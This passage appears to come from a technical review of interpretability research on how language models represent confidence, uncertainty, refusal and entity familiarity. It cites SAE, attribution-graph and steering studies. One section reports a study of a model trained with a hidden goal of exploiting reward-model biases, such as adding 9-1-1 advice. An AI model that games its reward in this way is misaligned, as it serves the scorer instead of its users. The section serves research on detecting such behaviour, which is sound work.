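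Averaging over a dataset causes part of the difficulty. An edge that contributes 0.2 on every example has the same average as one that contributes 0.4 on half of them and nothing on the rest, but only the first is generic within that dataset. To separate such cases, Rai and colleagues group the examples by which edges matter for each one and look for a circuit in each group. In mixtures of two tasks, every group contained examples of only one task. With pairs of variants, the method worked best where the differences were already large. It mostly kept the two variants apart in the 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred, but for the other pairs, its circuits were not consistently better separated than circuits from a random split.

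Recurrence counts also depend on how researchers prune a graph. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, varied the pruning of attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Each prompt has one graph, which Parekh pruned in nine different ways. Some settings kept few nodes and many of the edges between them, and others did the opposite. Each edge then gets a stability score:

s = number of settings that keep the edge / number of settings

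The average Jaccard similarity between two prunings of the same graph was 0.33 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama. Parekh chose the settings to differ, so prunings with ordinary settings might overlap more. Still, if the graphs of two prompts were pruned differently, an overlap of 0.33 between them is not enough to conclude that the model processes the prompts differently.

Parekh's method keeps only the edges with a score of 1. The resulting circuits were about 40 times smaller than the set of edges that survived at least one setting, and contained 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. Parekh also copied activations from a prompt with a different answer into the circuit's nodes and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. On 20 prompts, the shift was 19.4 for the stable nodes, 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes with similar influence in the graph. Copying activations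 into all the nodes that survived at least one setting gave a shift of 34.2. The prompts were short and factual, and it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or longer tasks.

Stability across prunings of one graph is different from recurrence across prompts. In a similar test with 25 settings, edges that survived every time had about 70 times more influence on average than edges that survived only once. A feature that raises the logits of all numbers may have strong edges in every addition graph, so it would probably survive repeated pruning too. Comparing prunings can make a count of recurrence more reliable, but it cannot replace a contrast or a test on an unrelated task.

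### A feature that is active in every chat

Generic features are sometimes interesting. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had given a hidden goal. Its training text included fictional research about the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models favour, for example, recipes that contain chocolate and legal answers that tell the user to call 9-1-1. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of the biases.

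One feature in this model represents the biases. In ordinary text, it is active almost only where the text mentions the fictional research or the biases that research describes. Lindsey and colleagues put each of 100 short questions and statements into a chat between a human and an assistant, and the feature was active in all 100 chats. Without the chat format, it was active for only one of them, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. One of the biases is about poems.

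They found five more features that seemed related to the biases:

| Feature | Active in chat format | Active without it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0% |
| Second | 19% | 1% |
| Third | 68% | 0% |
| Fourth | 92% | 0% |
| Fifth | 100% | 3% |

The main feature is active whatever the user asks, so a researcher who looked only at chats would probably dismiss it as uninteresting. Comparing two chats would miss it too, because it is active in both. Researchers can find what activates it only by comparing prompts with and without the chat format.

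The bias features also influence what the model writes. After a list of law schools, the model told the user to call 9-1-1 in 42% of 50 samples and encouraged the user to vote in 56%. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the features, these shares fell to 6% and 0%. In another chat, the model tended to follow a requested poem with a rhyme about the task. Inhibiting the features reduced the probability of this rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

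The bias features help explain why the model adds anything at all, but not why it mentions 9-1-1 in one chat and adds a rhyme in another. Features for law and poetry explain that difference, in combination with the bias features. Similarly, a confidence feature might be active in every chat and have no influence on which answer ranks first, yet still determine how sure the model is of each answer.

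### Dense features in sparse autoencoders

SAE training pushes most features to be active on few tokens, so researchers have wondered whether dense features are errors of the method. To test this, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, took an SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B (layer 25) and found the directions that its dense features span. They then removed those directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained.

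The new SAE had far fewer dense features than the old one, but it should have had about as many if the training method produced them by itself. As a control, the researchers removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense features, and many dense features appeared again. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense features. The signals behind these features therefore seem to be part of the model's residual stream.

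Many dense features come in opposite pairs. Like a transcoder, an SAE needs a separate feature for each sign of a signal. Sun and colleagues measure this with a score for each feature i:

sᵢ = the largest value, over all other features j, of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here e is the direction a feature reads and d is the direction it writes. If both cosine similarities are −0.95, the score is 0.90. Most features active on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Two nearly identical features would also score high, but the researchers found no such pairs.

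These pairs affect counts of how often a signal is present. If a signal is positive on 60% of tokens and negative on 40%, an SAE may show one feature active on 60% of tokens and another active on 40%. The model has a single signal that is always present but varies in sign and strength.

Sun and colleagues sort dense features into six classes and define a test for each:

| Class | What the features do | Test |
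|---|---|---|
| Position | Track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | Follow whichever topic is current in the text | Steering moves the continuation to the expected topic in over 75% of the cases where it changes |
| Null-space | Read directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores | Over 20% of the reading direction's length lies there |
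| Alphabet | Raise or lower tokens with the same first letter | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share it |
| Meaningful-word | Mark nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUROC above 0.75 for predicting when the feature is active |
| Principal-component | Reconstruct the direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with it above 0.75 |

Together the classes cover less than half of the dense features. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of non-dense features. They also expect that an SAE may split the underlying signals in the wrong way, because dense features are so often active together. The SAE can then reconstruct the activations as well from combinations of the true directions as from the directions themselves.

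The context-binding class shows that a feature can recur without keeping the same role. One pair in layer 12 followed facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. Within the same text, steering the pair moved the model's continuation towards the matching topic. The researchers used another language model to classify which of the two topics each continuation fitted. For the pairs that steering changed most, the classification was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples provided came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Counting shared features would treat such a pair as one generic feature, even though what it represents changes from text to text.

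The classes appear at different depths. Features that track sentences and paragraphs are most common before layer 10, and context-binding features are most common in the middle layers. The share of dense features then stays stable until the last two layers, where it rises. In layer 25, 20% of the dense features are alphabet features and 40% are null-space features.

### A dense pair that tracks entropy

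Generic features and confidence features are most likely to overlap among null-space features, because entropy neurons write to the effective null space. To find null-space features in layer 25, Sun and colleagues calculated how much of each feature's reading direction lies in the 10 directions that the unembedding matrix shrinks most. The share was below 0.2 for 99.6% of features. The remaining 0.4%, or about 65 features, form the null-space class, and 75% of them are dense.

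The threshold of 0.2 is fairly low. The residual stream in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries, so a random direction would have a share of about √(10/2,304), or 0.07. A feature with a share of 0.2 has only 4% of its squared length in these directions and reads mostly from the rest of the stream. Being in the class is therefore a reason to test whether a feature affects confidence, but showing that it does requires an ablation.

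The texts that activate these features have no obvious theme, so Sun and colleagues ablated the features with a share above 0.3 and measured the change in entropy on 10,000 tokens of web text. To ablate a feature, they set the residual stream's value along the feature's output direction to a constant. They treated each opposite pair as one feature and compared the results with those for 50 random features.

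Some null-space features changed entropy much more than the random ones did, and feature 14325 had by far the largest effect. It forms an opposite pair with feature 13748, and their combined activation is strongly correlated with the entropy of the model's prediction. Ablating the pair lowered entropy, so the pair normally makes the model less sure. The ablation had much less effect when the researchers froze the scale of the final normalisation at its original value, so most of the pair's influence on confidence passes through the normalisation, as it does for entropy neurons.

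The correlation and the two ablations together are good evidence that this pair carries a signal for regulating entropy. The experiment does not show whether the signal improves calibration, because Sun and colleagues measured how sure the model was but not how often it was right. They also studied the pair in only one model, which has 2 billion parameters.

Ablating other null-space features had a negligible effect on entropy, which means that many dense null-space features are not confidence features. Sun and colleagues suggest that some of these instead carry a signal for attention sinks, the tokens that attention heads attend to when no other token is relevant.

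Discarding dense features as noise would also be a mistake. Sun and colleagues argue against recent attempts to eliminate dense features by penalising them during SAE training. The penalty could remove the pair that tracks entropy, or spread its signal over many features that are harder to recognise. A filter that deletes every feature common to many circuits could also remove the pair, because the model must set some level of confidence for every token.

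A better filter would look for features that differ between confident and uncertain prompts across many topics. For example, the prompts "The hat was red and new. Its colour was" and "The hat was red or blue. Its colour was" are equally long and almost identical, but the model should be sure of the colour only in the first. Features for "blue" would also differ between them, so researchers would need similar pairs about cities, dates and names. Dense features may be active in both prompts of a pair, so researchers would have to compare how strongly they activate.

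A feature that regulates confidence should change in the same direction in all of these pairs, whereas a feature for blue would change in only one, and a feature for numbers might change in the pair about dates. Researchers could then ablate the features that pass this test, once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it frozen, to see which ones change the model's confidence and whether they do so through the normalisation scale.

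## Default "can't answer" features and the signals that switch them off

Entropy neurons lower a model's confidence by spreading probability over more tokens. A model can also decline a question it can't answer, which shifts probability from possible answers to a refusal. Suppose a user asks which sport a stranger plays. If the model gives five sports 20% each, the entropy is 2.3 bits. If it instead gives 95% to "I", the first word of an apology, and 1% to each sport, the entropy is 0.4 bits. The model has no information about the stranger in either case, so low entropy at the start of a reply doesn't show that it has an answer.

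### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Lindsey and colleagues studied what makes Claude 3.5 Haiku decline to answer. Without a chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", a plausible guess for an unfamiliar name. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, the model apologised and wrote that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

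The attribution graph for the first token of the apology contains two competing paths. In one, features related to sport activate features that raise the logits of sport names. In the other, "can't answer" features raise the logits of tokens that start an apology. The "can't answer" features are also active in other texts where an assistant questions the premise of a request or writes that it lacks information.

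"Assistant" features, which are active in almost any chat, activate the "can't answer" features directly, and "unfamiliar name" features add to this activation. The tokens of the name and a general feature for first names activate the "unfamiliar name" features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the "can't answer" and "unfamiliar name" features are both on by default, so the model treats a question as unanswerable, and a name as unfamiliar, until other features switch these defaults off.

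In the Michael Jordan prompt, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, which are weaker than in the Batkin prompt or inactive. The Jordan features and the general path that favours any sport then make "Basketball" the top output.

### A familiar author and the wrong paper

The same circuit may explain a hallucination. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When the user asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, the model apologised instead of naming a paper.

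In the Batson prompt, two features for unknown names were active and none of the "known answer" features were. In the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name, and that this switched off the default "can't answer" features even though the model could not name one of his papers. Once it had begun to answer, a famous paper from his field was a reasonable guess.

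Weak inhibition could be enough to cause this. To use invented numbers, suppose the chat format adds 3 to the "can't answer" features, an unfamiliar name adds 2, and the "known" features subtract 6 at full strength. Batkin's name gives a total of 5, so the model declines. Jordan's gives 3 − 6, which counts as zero because these features cannot be negative. If Karpathy's name activates the "known" features at half strength, the total is 3 − 3 = 0, so the "can't answer" features are fully off, as they are for Jordan.

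The researchers tested their account by changing features in the original model:

| Prompt | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | Activate "known" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan | Inhibit "known answer" features | Sometimes replies with words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan | Activate "unfamiliar name" features | Does not decline |
| Batson | Activate "known answer" features | Hallucinates, with a stronger effect at higher activations |
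| Karpathy | Strongly inhibit "known" features | Eventually declines |

Most of these results fit the account and are good evidence that the features can affect whether the model declines, but the third row does not fit. Lindsey and colleagues also had to use strengths well above the features' normal activations, and they think they found only part of the mechanism.

The explanation of the hallucination is based on one prompt. Inhibiting features that suppress refusals should make a refusal more likely whether or not the model knows the answer, so the Karpathy result does not show that misplaced familiarity caused this error. A stronger test would use many familiar authors, some whose papers the model can name and some whose papers it can't. If the "known" features were equally active for both groups, they would be responding to the name rather than to knowledge of a paper. It is also unclear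 how many of the model's hallucinations arise this way.

### Features for known and unknown names

Lindsey and colleagues built on earlier work with open models. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues collected the names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B to complete sentences about them and repeated the main analyses on Llama 3.1 8B. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

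The researchers then ran SAEs on the last token of each name and scored every feature:

separation = share of known names where it is active − share of unknown names where it is active

A feature active on 90% of known players and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8 for players. To score features that mark unknown names, Ferrando and colleagues subtracted the known rate from the unknown rate instead. To find general features, they ranked each one by its lowest score across the four types, so a feature that scored 0.8 for players but only 0.3 for songs would rank no higher than 0.3. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens, which would remove dense features.

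The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The second was also active on the non-existent film "20 Angry Men". As a further check, the researchers used 283 song titles from after the models' training cutoff:

| Model | Known-entity feature active | Unknown-entity feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
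| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction, but in the two Gemma models the unknown-entity feature missed almost half of the songs. Some of the missed titles may have appeared in the training data.

Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat versions of the models on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse to answer nearly every time, while adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals. Preventing the model from writing to the unknown-entity direction reduced refusals considerably. The effects were weaker in the two larger models, and in Llama the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals.

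Ferrando and colleagues found these features with SAEs trained on the base model, which Google had not yet trained to decline questions. They suggest that chat training connected an existing familiarity signal to refusals. This fits the behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which guessed "Pickleball" when prompted without the chat format but apologised when prompted with it.

The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma 2 2B, some attention heads in later layers copy facts from the name to the end of the sentence. Adding the unknown-entity direction made these heads attend less to the name, even for known entities. Steering may therefore produce refusals partly by making the answer harder to retrieve.

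### Steering compared with ordinary use

The steering vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream, so adding them may affect the model in ways that the feature never does on real text. The result is also sensitive to steering strength. In one of Ferrando and colleagues' examples, Gemma 2 2B invented a birthplace for the player Leo Barnhorst when it wasn't steered. It declined to answer at strengths of 200 to 400, began to describe him as a professional soccer player at 500, and declined again at 600.

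Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same two features at values they take on real inputs. They paired questions about known and unknown entities, copied the feature's value from the unknown one into the run for the known one, and calculated

share transferred = rise in refusals after copying / natural difference in refusals

Che and Li reproduced the strong steering effect, but copying natural values transferred only a small fraction of the difference between how often the model declined questions about unknown entities and known ones. For example, using invented numbers, if the model declined 60% of questions about unknown entities and 20% about known ones, and copying raised the second figure to 24%, the fraction would be 4/40, or 10%. The test found an effect for a separate refusal direction, so it can detect a feature that matters at natural values.

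This is the most serious challenge to the 2024 result. The models may still use familiarity when they decline, because many features may carry the signal together. Che and Li therefore also tested the average difference between activations on known and unknown names, which doesn't depend on an SAE. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this difference into questions about known entities had a strong effect, but removing it from questions about unknown ones had a weak effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removal worked better than copying. The Llama result would make sense if the model had several redundant signals, since removing one would leave the others. The same concern applies to Claude 3.5 Haiku because of the high strengths that Lindsey and colleagues needed, but no one appears to have run this test on it.

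Steering can also change how a reply begins without changing whether the model answers. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B on questions it had answered wrongly. Steering could make every reply open like a refusal, but only about a third went on to decline. Forcing the same opening words without changing the activations worked equally well. Studies that measure only the first token of a refusal may therefore overstate the effect of steering.

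Kazei's results also suggest that declining is not the default in every model. Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 of 488 questions about events after its training cutoff, nearly all of which mentioned a year, but none of 296 questions about earlier facts. It was wrong on two-thirds of the obscure earlier questions, so the date seems to have triggered the refusals more than a lack of knowledge did. Kazei found no single feature for making up an answer, and suggests that the model makes one up whenever it tries to answer and the fact is missing.

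### Familiarity and knowing the answer

These features would be a basis for calibrated confidence if they tracked what a model knows. But Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the circuit reflects a deeper awareness of the model's knowledge or only a plausible guess based on which names are familiar.

The way Ferrando and colleagues chose their features favours the second reading. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the name comes before the request. A language model processes text from left to right, so the feature's activation on the name would be the same if the rest of the sentence were about the film's length. That activation can represent whether the model can recall facts about the film, but not whether it can recall the director. In a question such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", the request comes first and the activation could depend on it, but the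 researchers did not select features for that dependence.

A model can recognise a name but know few facts about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. At every size, a probe separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Yet from the smallest model to the largest, the models answered questions about only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts. More lenient grading raised these counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33. The models also almost never used the familiarity signal to decline, doing so in only two of 2,520 answers, although two-thirds of the answers were about obscure or invented athletes.

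*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that the gap widens for more prominent entities, since prominence makes a model much more likely to know a name but only slightly more likely to know a date. This is probably because each fact must itself appear often enough in the training text. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), two current models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of invented names as specific people.

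Errors like the Karpathy one should be hard to detect from a familiarity signal. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated wrong answers that depend strongly on the name from those that do not, by blocking attention to the name and measuring how much the prediction changed. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is a name-dependent error, because the model has a real association between Obama and Chicago. In LLaMA-3-8B, a probe on the last token distinguished correct answers from name-dependent errors with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.93 for the other errors. After training to decline, the model declined 33% of new questions in the name-dependent group and 82% in the other group.

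Even in the most popular group of subjects, only about 29% of errors were false associations, meaning errors that depended on the name. They made up 14% of all answers and other errors made up 34%, though this split depends on where the researchers set the threshold. A familiarity signal could therefore still help a model decline many questions it would get wrong.

Some evidence suggests that models also have signals that go beyond names. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that probes trained to detect made-up entities also detected wrong answers in mathematics. But these probes are applied as the model writes its answer, so they do not show that a model has a signal, before it starts writing, for whether it can answer. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown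 entities, and steering with the entity features changed this only slightly.

Che and Li cite a 2026 replication by Vicentino in a Qwen model, where steering a single entity feature did not improve calibration and ablating several increased hallucination.

### Do these features activate entropy neurons?

An unfamiliar name could make a model less sure by activating entropy neurons, but no published study appears to have tested this. Stolfo and colleagues studied base models, which have not been trained to decline questions, and traced the neurons' activity in repeated text to induction heads. Ferrando and colleagues found no substantial correlation between their entity features and the entropy of the next token. This is only weak evidence against a direct link, because they compared the two at the same position, and a feature on a name might affect entropy several tokens later, where the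 answer begins.

Even if unfamiliar names raise entropy there, entropy neurons may not be the cause. Cheang and colleagues found higher entropy when little information about the subject reached the end of the prompt. For example, a model that retrieves no facts about a person's father will spread its probability over many possible names. The unknown-entity feature could add to the entropy by reducing attention to the name. The graphs from Claude 3.5 Haiku can't show whether entropy neurons are responsible, because they hold the normalisation denominators fixed, which hides most of what these neurons do.

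Gemma 2 2B would be a good model for testing whether the unknown-entity feature raises entropy through a pair of dense features, since researchers have found both entity features and a dense pair that tracks entropy in it. They could set the unknown-entity feature to values it has when the model reads real names, then measure entropy where the answer begins, once with the dense pair free to change and once with it held at its original values. If entropy rose equally in both runs, the effect would not depend on that pair.

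## Separating features of uncertainty from features of error

A model can be unsure of a right answer or sure of a wrong one. Most experiments on entropy neurons and dense features measured how unsure the model was without checking how often its answers were right. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, measured both. They looked for SAE features linked to uncertainty, wrong answers or both, then switched some off to see how accuracy and entropy changed.

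### Four groups of questions

Patel and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities the model gave to the four answer options. This entropy is at most 1.39, using natural logarithms. They used half of the 14,042 questions to find features and kept the other half for validation.

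In the first half, they counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and left out the rest. Each quarter has about 1,755 questions, which they divided again by whether the model was right:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A | B |
| Uncertain | C | D |

They then made two comparisons for every feature. Comparing C with A tests whether the feature is more active when the model is unsure, among questions the model gets right. Comparing B with A tests whether the feature is more active when the model is wrong, among questions where the model is confident. Neither comparison uses group D.

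For each comparison they used the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the activations and checks whether those of one group tend to rank higher. A feature passed if the p-value was below 0.05 and its average activation was higher in the uncertain or wrong group. They measured the size of the difference with Cohen's d:

d = (μ₁ − μ₂) / s

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two group averages and s is the standard deviation within the groups. If a feature averages 2.6 on uncertain questions and 1.8 on confident ones, with a standard deviation of 1, d is 0.8.

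| Features | More active in | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | C than A | 700 | 7,766 |
| Error only | B than A | 255 | 3,778 |
| Mixed | Both C and B than A | 102 | 934 |

The strongest uncertainty features had a d above 6, so their activations on confident and uncertain questions hardly overlapped. Error features and mixed features stayed below 0.8. In all three groups, the differences were larger in later layers.

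The label "only" is weak because it means that the other comparison found no significant difference, which can also happen when a group is too small. Group B probably contains few questions, since models are usually right when they are confident. When Patel and colleagues instead split the questions at the median, so that every question belonged to a group, the number of mixed features grew 4.6-fold in Llama and 2.9-fold in Gemma. About 90% of Llama's mixed features stayed mixed, but only 7.5% of its error features stayed in their category, and most of the rest became mixed.

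### Fewer features than chance predicts

Llama has 32 layers, and the SAE for each layer has 32,768 features, for a total of about 1.05 million. Even if none of them were related to confidence, about 5% would pass a test at p < 0.05, and half of those, about 26,000 per comparison, would be in the direction the researchers were looking for. Yet only 802 passed the uncertainty comparison and 357 passed the error comparison. In Gemma, where chance predicts about 17,000, 8,700 features passed the uncertainty comparison and 4,712 passed the error comparison.

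Some filter must therefore have removed most of the features, but Patel and colleagues describe no filter beyond the p-value and the direction of the difference. The most likely explanation is that most features were never active. An SAE activates few features on any token, and the researchers suppress features at the last token of the prompt, which is probably the same token for every question. If they also recorded activations there, most features would be zero on all the questions, and a feature that is always zero cannot differ between groups.

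The researchers did not correct for multiple tests, so the number of false positives depends on how many features could have passed. If about 14,000 of Llama's features could be tested, or about 450 per layer, 357 would pass by chance alone, and all of its error features could be false positives. Chance cannot explain uncertainty features with a d above 6.

### Switching the features off

To suppress a set of features, Patel and colleagues run the residual stream x through the SAE, set the activations of those features to zero, and add the resulting change to the original stream:

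x′ = x − Σ aᵢdᵢ, summed over the suppressed features

Here aᵢ is a feature's activation and dᵢ its output direction. This kind of edit keeps whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Replacing x with the SAE's reconstruction would remove it, and the effect of that loss would be hard to separate from the effect of suppressing the features, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. Patel and colleagues also checked that running the SAE without suppressing anything left accuracy and entropy unchanged, but this check could not have failed, because the formula gives x′ = x when nothing is suppressed.

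They tested up to five features per layer from each category, starting with the largest d, and suppressed them one at a time. Some uncertainty features were important for answering. The largest drop in Llama's accuracy was 10.2 percentage points, from suppressing a feature in its last layer, and the largest drop in Gemma's was 8.7. But in Llama, 63 of the 160 uncertainty features they tested could each be suppressed with lower entropy and no loss of accuracy. Suppressing all 63 together lowered entropy by 0.38 and hardly changed accuracy.

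A large loss of accuracy does not show that a feature represents uncertainty, because the feature might be a generic one that raises the logits of all four option letters and happens to be more active on hard questions.

Suppressing error features had almost no effect on accuracy. Of the 137 features tested in Llama, 68% produced a change close to zero, and the average change was −0.03 points. The average change in Gemma was −0.01 points.

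Among the mixed features, Patel and colleagues kept those whose individual suppression lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. This left 55 in Llama and 39 in Gemma, which they suppressed together on the validation questions. As a control, they suppressed the same number of random active features in each layer, chosen by the same rule:

| Model | Features suppressed | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
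| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 61.91% | 0.824 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 61.96% | 0.818 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55 mixed | 63.01% | 0.205 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Random | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39 mixed | 67.85% | 0.278 |

The fall in entropy is far too large to come from choosing 55 features at random. The gain in accuracy is less impressive. Llama gave about 77 more right answers out of 7,021, and Gemma gave about 14 more, which could easily be chance. The control also matches the number of features but not the size of the change to the residual stream, and a random feature that is only weakly active will have little effect whatever its role. Lamsiyah and colleagues list edits of matched size among the controls such experiments need.

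The accuracy gain depends on how the researchers chose the features. When they kept every mixed feature in Llama whose suppression lowered entropy, regardless of its effect on accuracy, 86 features qualified, including the original 55. Suppressing all 86 lowered entropy by 0.60, about as much as suppressing the original 55, but accuracy fell by 10.8 points instead of rising by 1.1.

The features chosen on one dataset had similar effects on others. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and RACE tests reading comprehension:

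| Chosen on → tested on | Llama: accuracy | Llama: entropy | Gemma: accuracy | Gemma: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU → ARC-Challenge | +0.81 | −0.495 | +0.23 | −0.102 |
| MMLU → RACE | +0.70 | −0.455 | +0.63 | −0.291 |
| RACE → MMLU | +0.75 | −0.245 | +0.16 | −0.040 |

All six changes have the expected sign, which makes it unlikely that the features only capture quirks of MMLU. But every dataset uses multiple-choice questions, so the features might have more to do with choosing a letter than with confidence in general.

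### Why lower entropy is not better calibration

Suppressing the 55 mixed features made Llama slightly more accurate and much more certain. Patel and colleagues do not report a calibration score, but their figures give a lower limit on ECE. The calculation below is not theirs and assumes they measured entropy in nats.

Let p_max be the probability of the top option, which is the model's confidence in its answer. No option has a higher probability, so −ln pᵢ is at least −ln p_max for every option. Entropy is a weighted average of these terms, which gives

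H = Σᵢ pᵢ(−ln pᵢ) ≥ −ln p_max, and therefore p_max ≥ e^(−H)

For probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy H is 0.94 and the lower limit on confidence, e^(−H), is 0.39, well below the true value of 0.7. Because e^(−H) is convex, its average over many questions is at least its value at the average entropy. Llama's average entropy after suppression was 0.205, so its average confidence was at least e^(−0.205), or 0.81.

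Its accuracy was 0.63. ECE averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so it can't be smaller than the gap between overall average confidence and overall accuracy. The ECE after suppression was therefore at least 0.18. A tighter inequality, 1 − p_max ≤ H/2 with H in bits, raises the minimum average confidence to 0.85 and the minimum ECE to 0.22. If the published entropies were already in bits, both minimums would be higher.

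Entropy also limits how confident Llama could have been before suppression. For a given p_max, entropy is highest when the other three options share the remaining probability equally. An average entropy of 0.824 therefore allows an average confidence of at most 0.76, compared with an accuracy of 0.62. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by at most 0.14 before suppression and by at least 0.18 after, so suppression made the model more overconfident on average.

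In Gemma, the same calculation gives a gap between confidence and accuracy of at least 0.08 after suppression. When the researchers chose Llama's features by entropy alone, confidence stayed above 0.80 while accuracy fell to 51%, a gap of at least 0.29.

### Reading the mixed features instead

Patel and colleagues describe the mixed features as harmful to the model's output because suppressing a selected subset of them raises accuracy. Yet some mixed features are also the best predictors of whether an answer is right. A classifier that used only three mixed features from layer 18 separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.787. Classifiers that used error features performed near chance, which is consistent with many of those features being false positives.

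Plain entropy did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.805, but it is available only after the model has run all 32 layers.

The researchers used the three-feature classifier to decide which questions Llama should answer. When Llama answered only if the predicted chance of being right was at least 0.6, it answered 53% of the questions and got 81% of those right, compared with 62% when it answered every question. They also tried giving the model a fifth option, "I don't know". It then answered 91.2% of the questions and got 63.7% of those right. The classifier did slightly better, reaching 66.0% accuracy with 89.6% of the questions answered. Its AUROC suggests that abstaining on high entropy would do at least as well, so comparing the classifier with an entropy threshold would be a more useful test than comparing it with the fifth option.

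The published results for each threshold also show how well calibrated the classifier is. Subtracting the right answers at one threshold from those at the next gives the accuracy in each range:

| Predicted chance of being right | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 728 | 27% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 904 | 36% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 867 | 45% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 813 | 51% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 706 | 59% |
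| 0.7 or more | 3,003 | 87% |

Accuracy falls within the predicted limits in nearly every range. Researchers can therefore get a fairly well calibrated estimate by reading the same category of features whose removal can cause severe overconfidence. This estimate comes from a classifier trained on thousands of labelled MMLU answers. Patel and colleagues also applied a classifier trained on MMLU to ARC-Challenge without retraining, but good ranking there would not show that its probabilities stayed calibrated.

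### Discovery scores and real effects

Patel and colleagues found features by comparing activations, then tested those with the largest differences. They suppressed 137 of the 255 error features in Llama and 195 of the 3,778 in Gemma, one at a time. Their finding that error features have no effect is less general if the features with the largest differences are not the ones with the largest effects.

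*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a proof and evidence that a feature can predict a model's output without affecting it. Suppose two activations x₁ and x₂ are always equal on real text, and the output depends only on x₂. Then x₁ predicts the output perfectly, but changing x₁ alone does nothing. No amount of ordinary text could reveal that x₁ has no effect, because x₁ and x₂ never differ there.

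A better prediction uses the model's gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change in each activation. For an intervention that adds an edit Δ to the activations x, the predicted change in the output F is

α = average of Δ(x) · ∇F(x)

Guo and colleagues call this the attribution of the intervention. They compared it with the change that a linear regression on the feature's activation would predict. The tasks included naming capitals, finding antonyms and simple arithmetic, and the output was the log-probability of the answer. The last two columns show how often each method predicted the correct sign when ablating a single feature had any effect:

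| Model | Attribution as a share of the regression's prediction (median) | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

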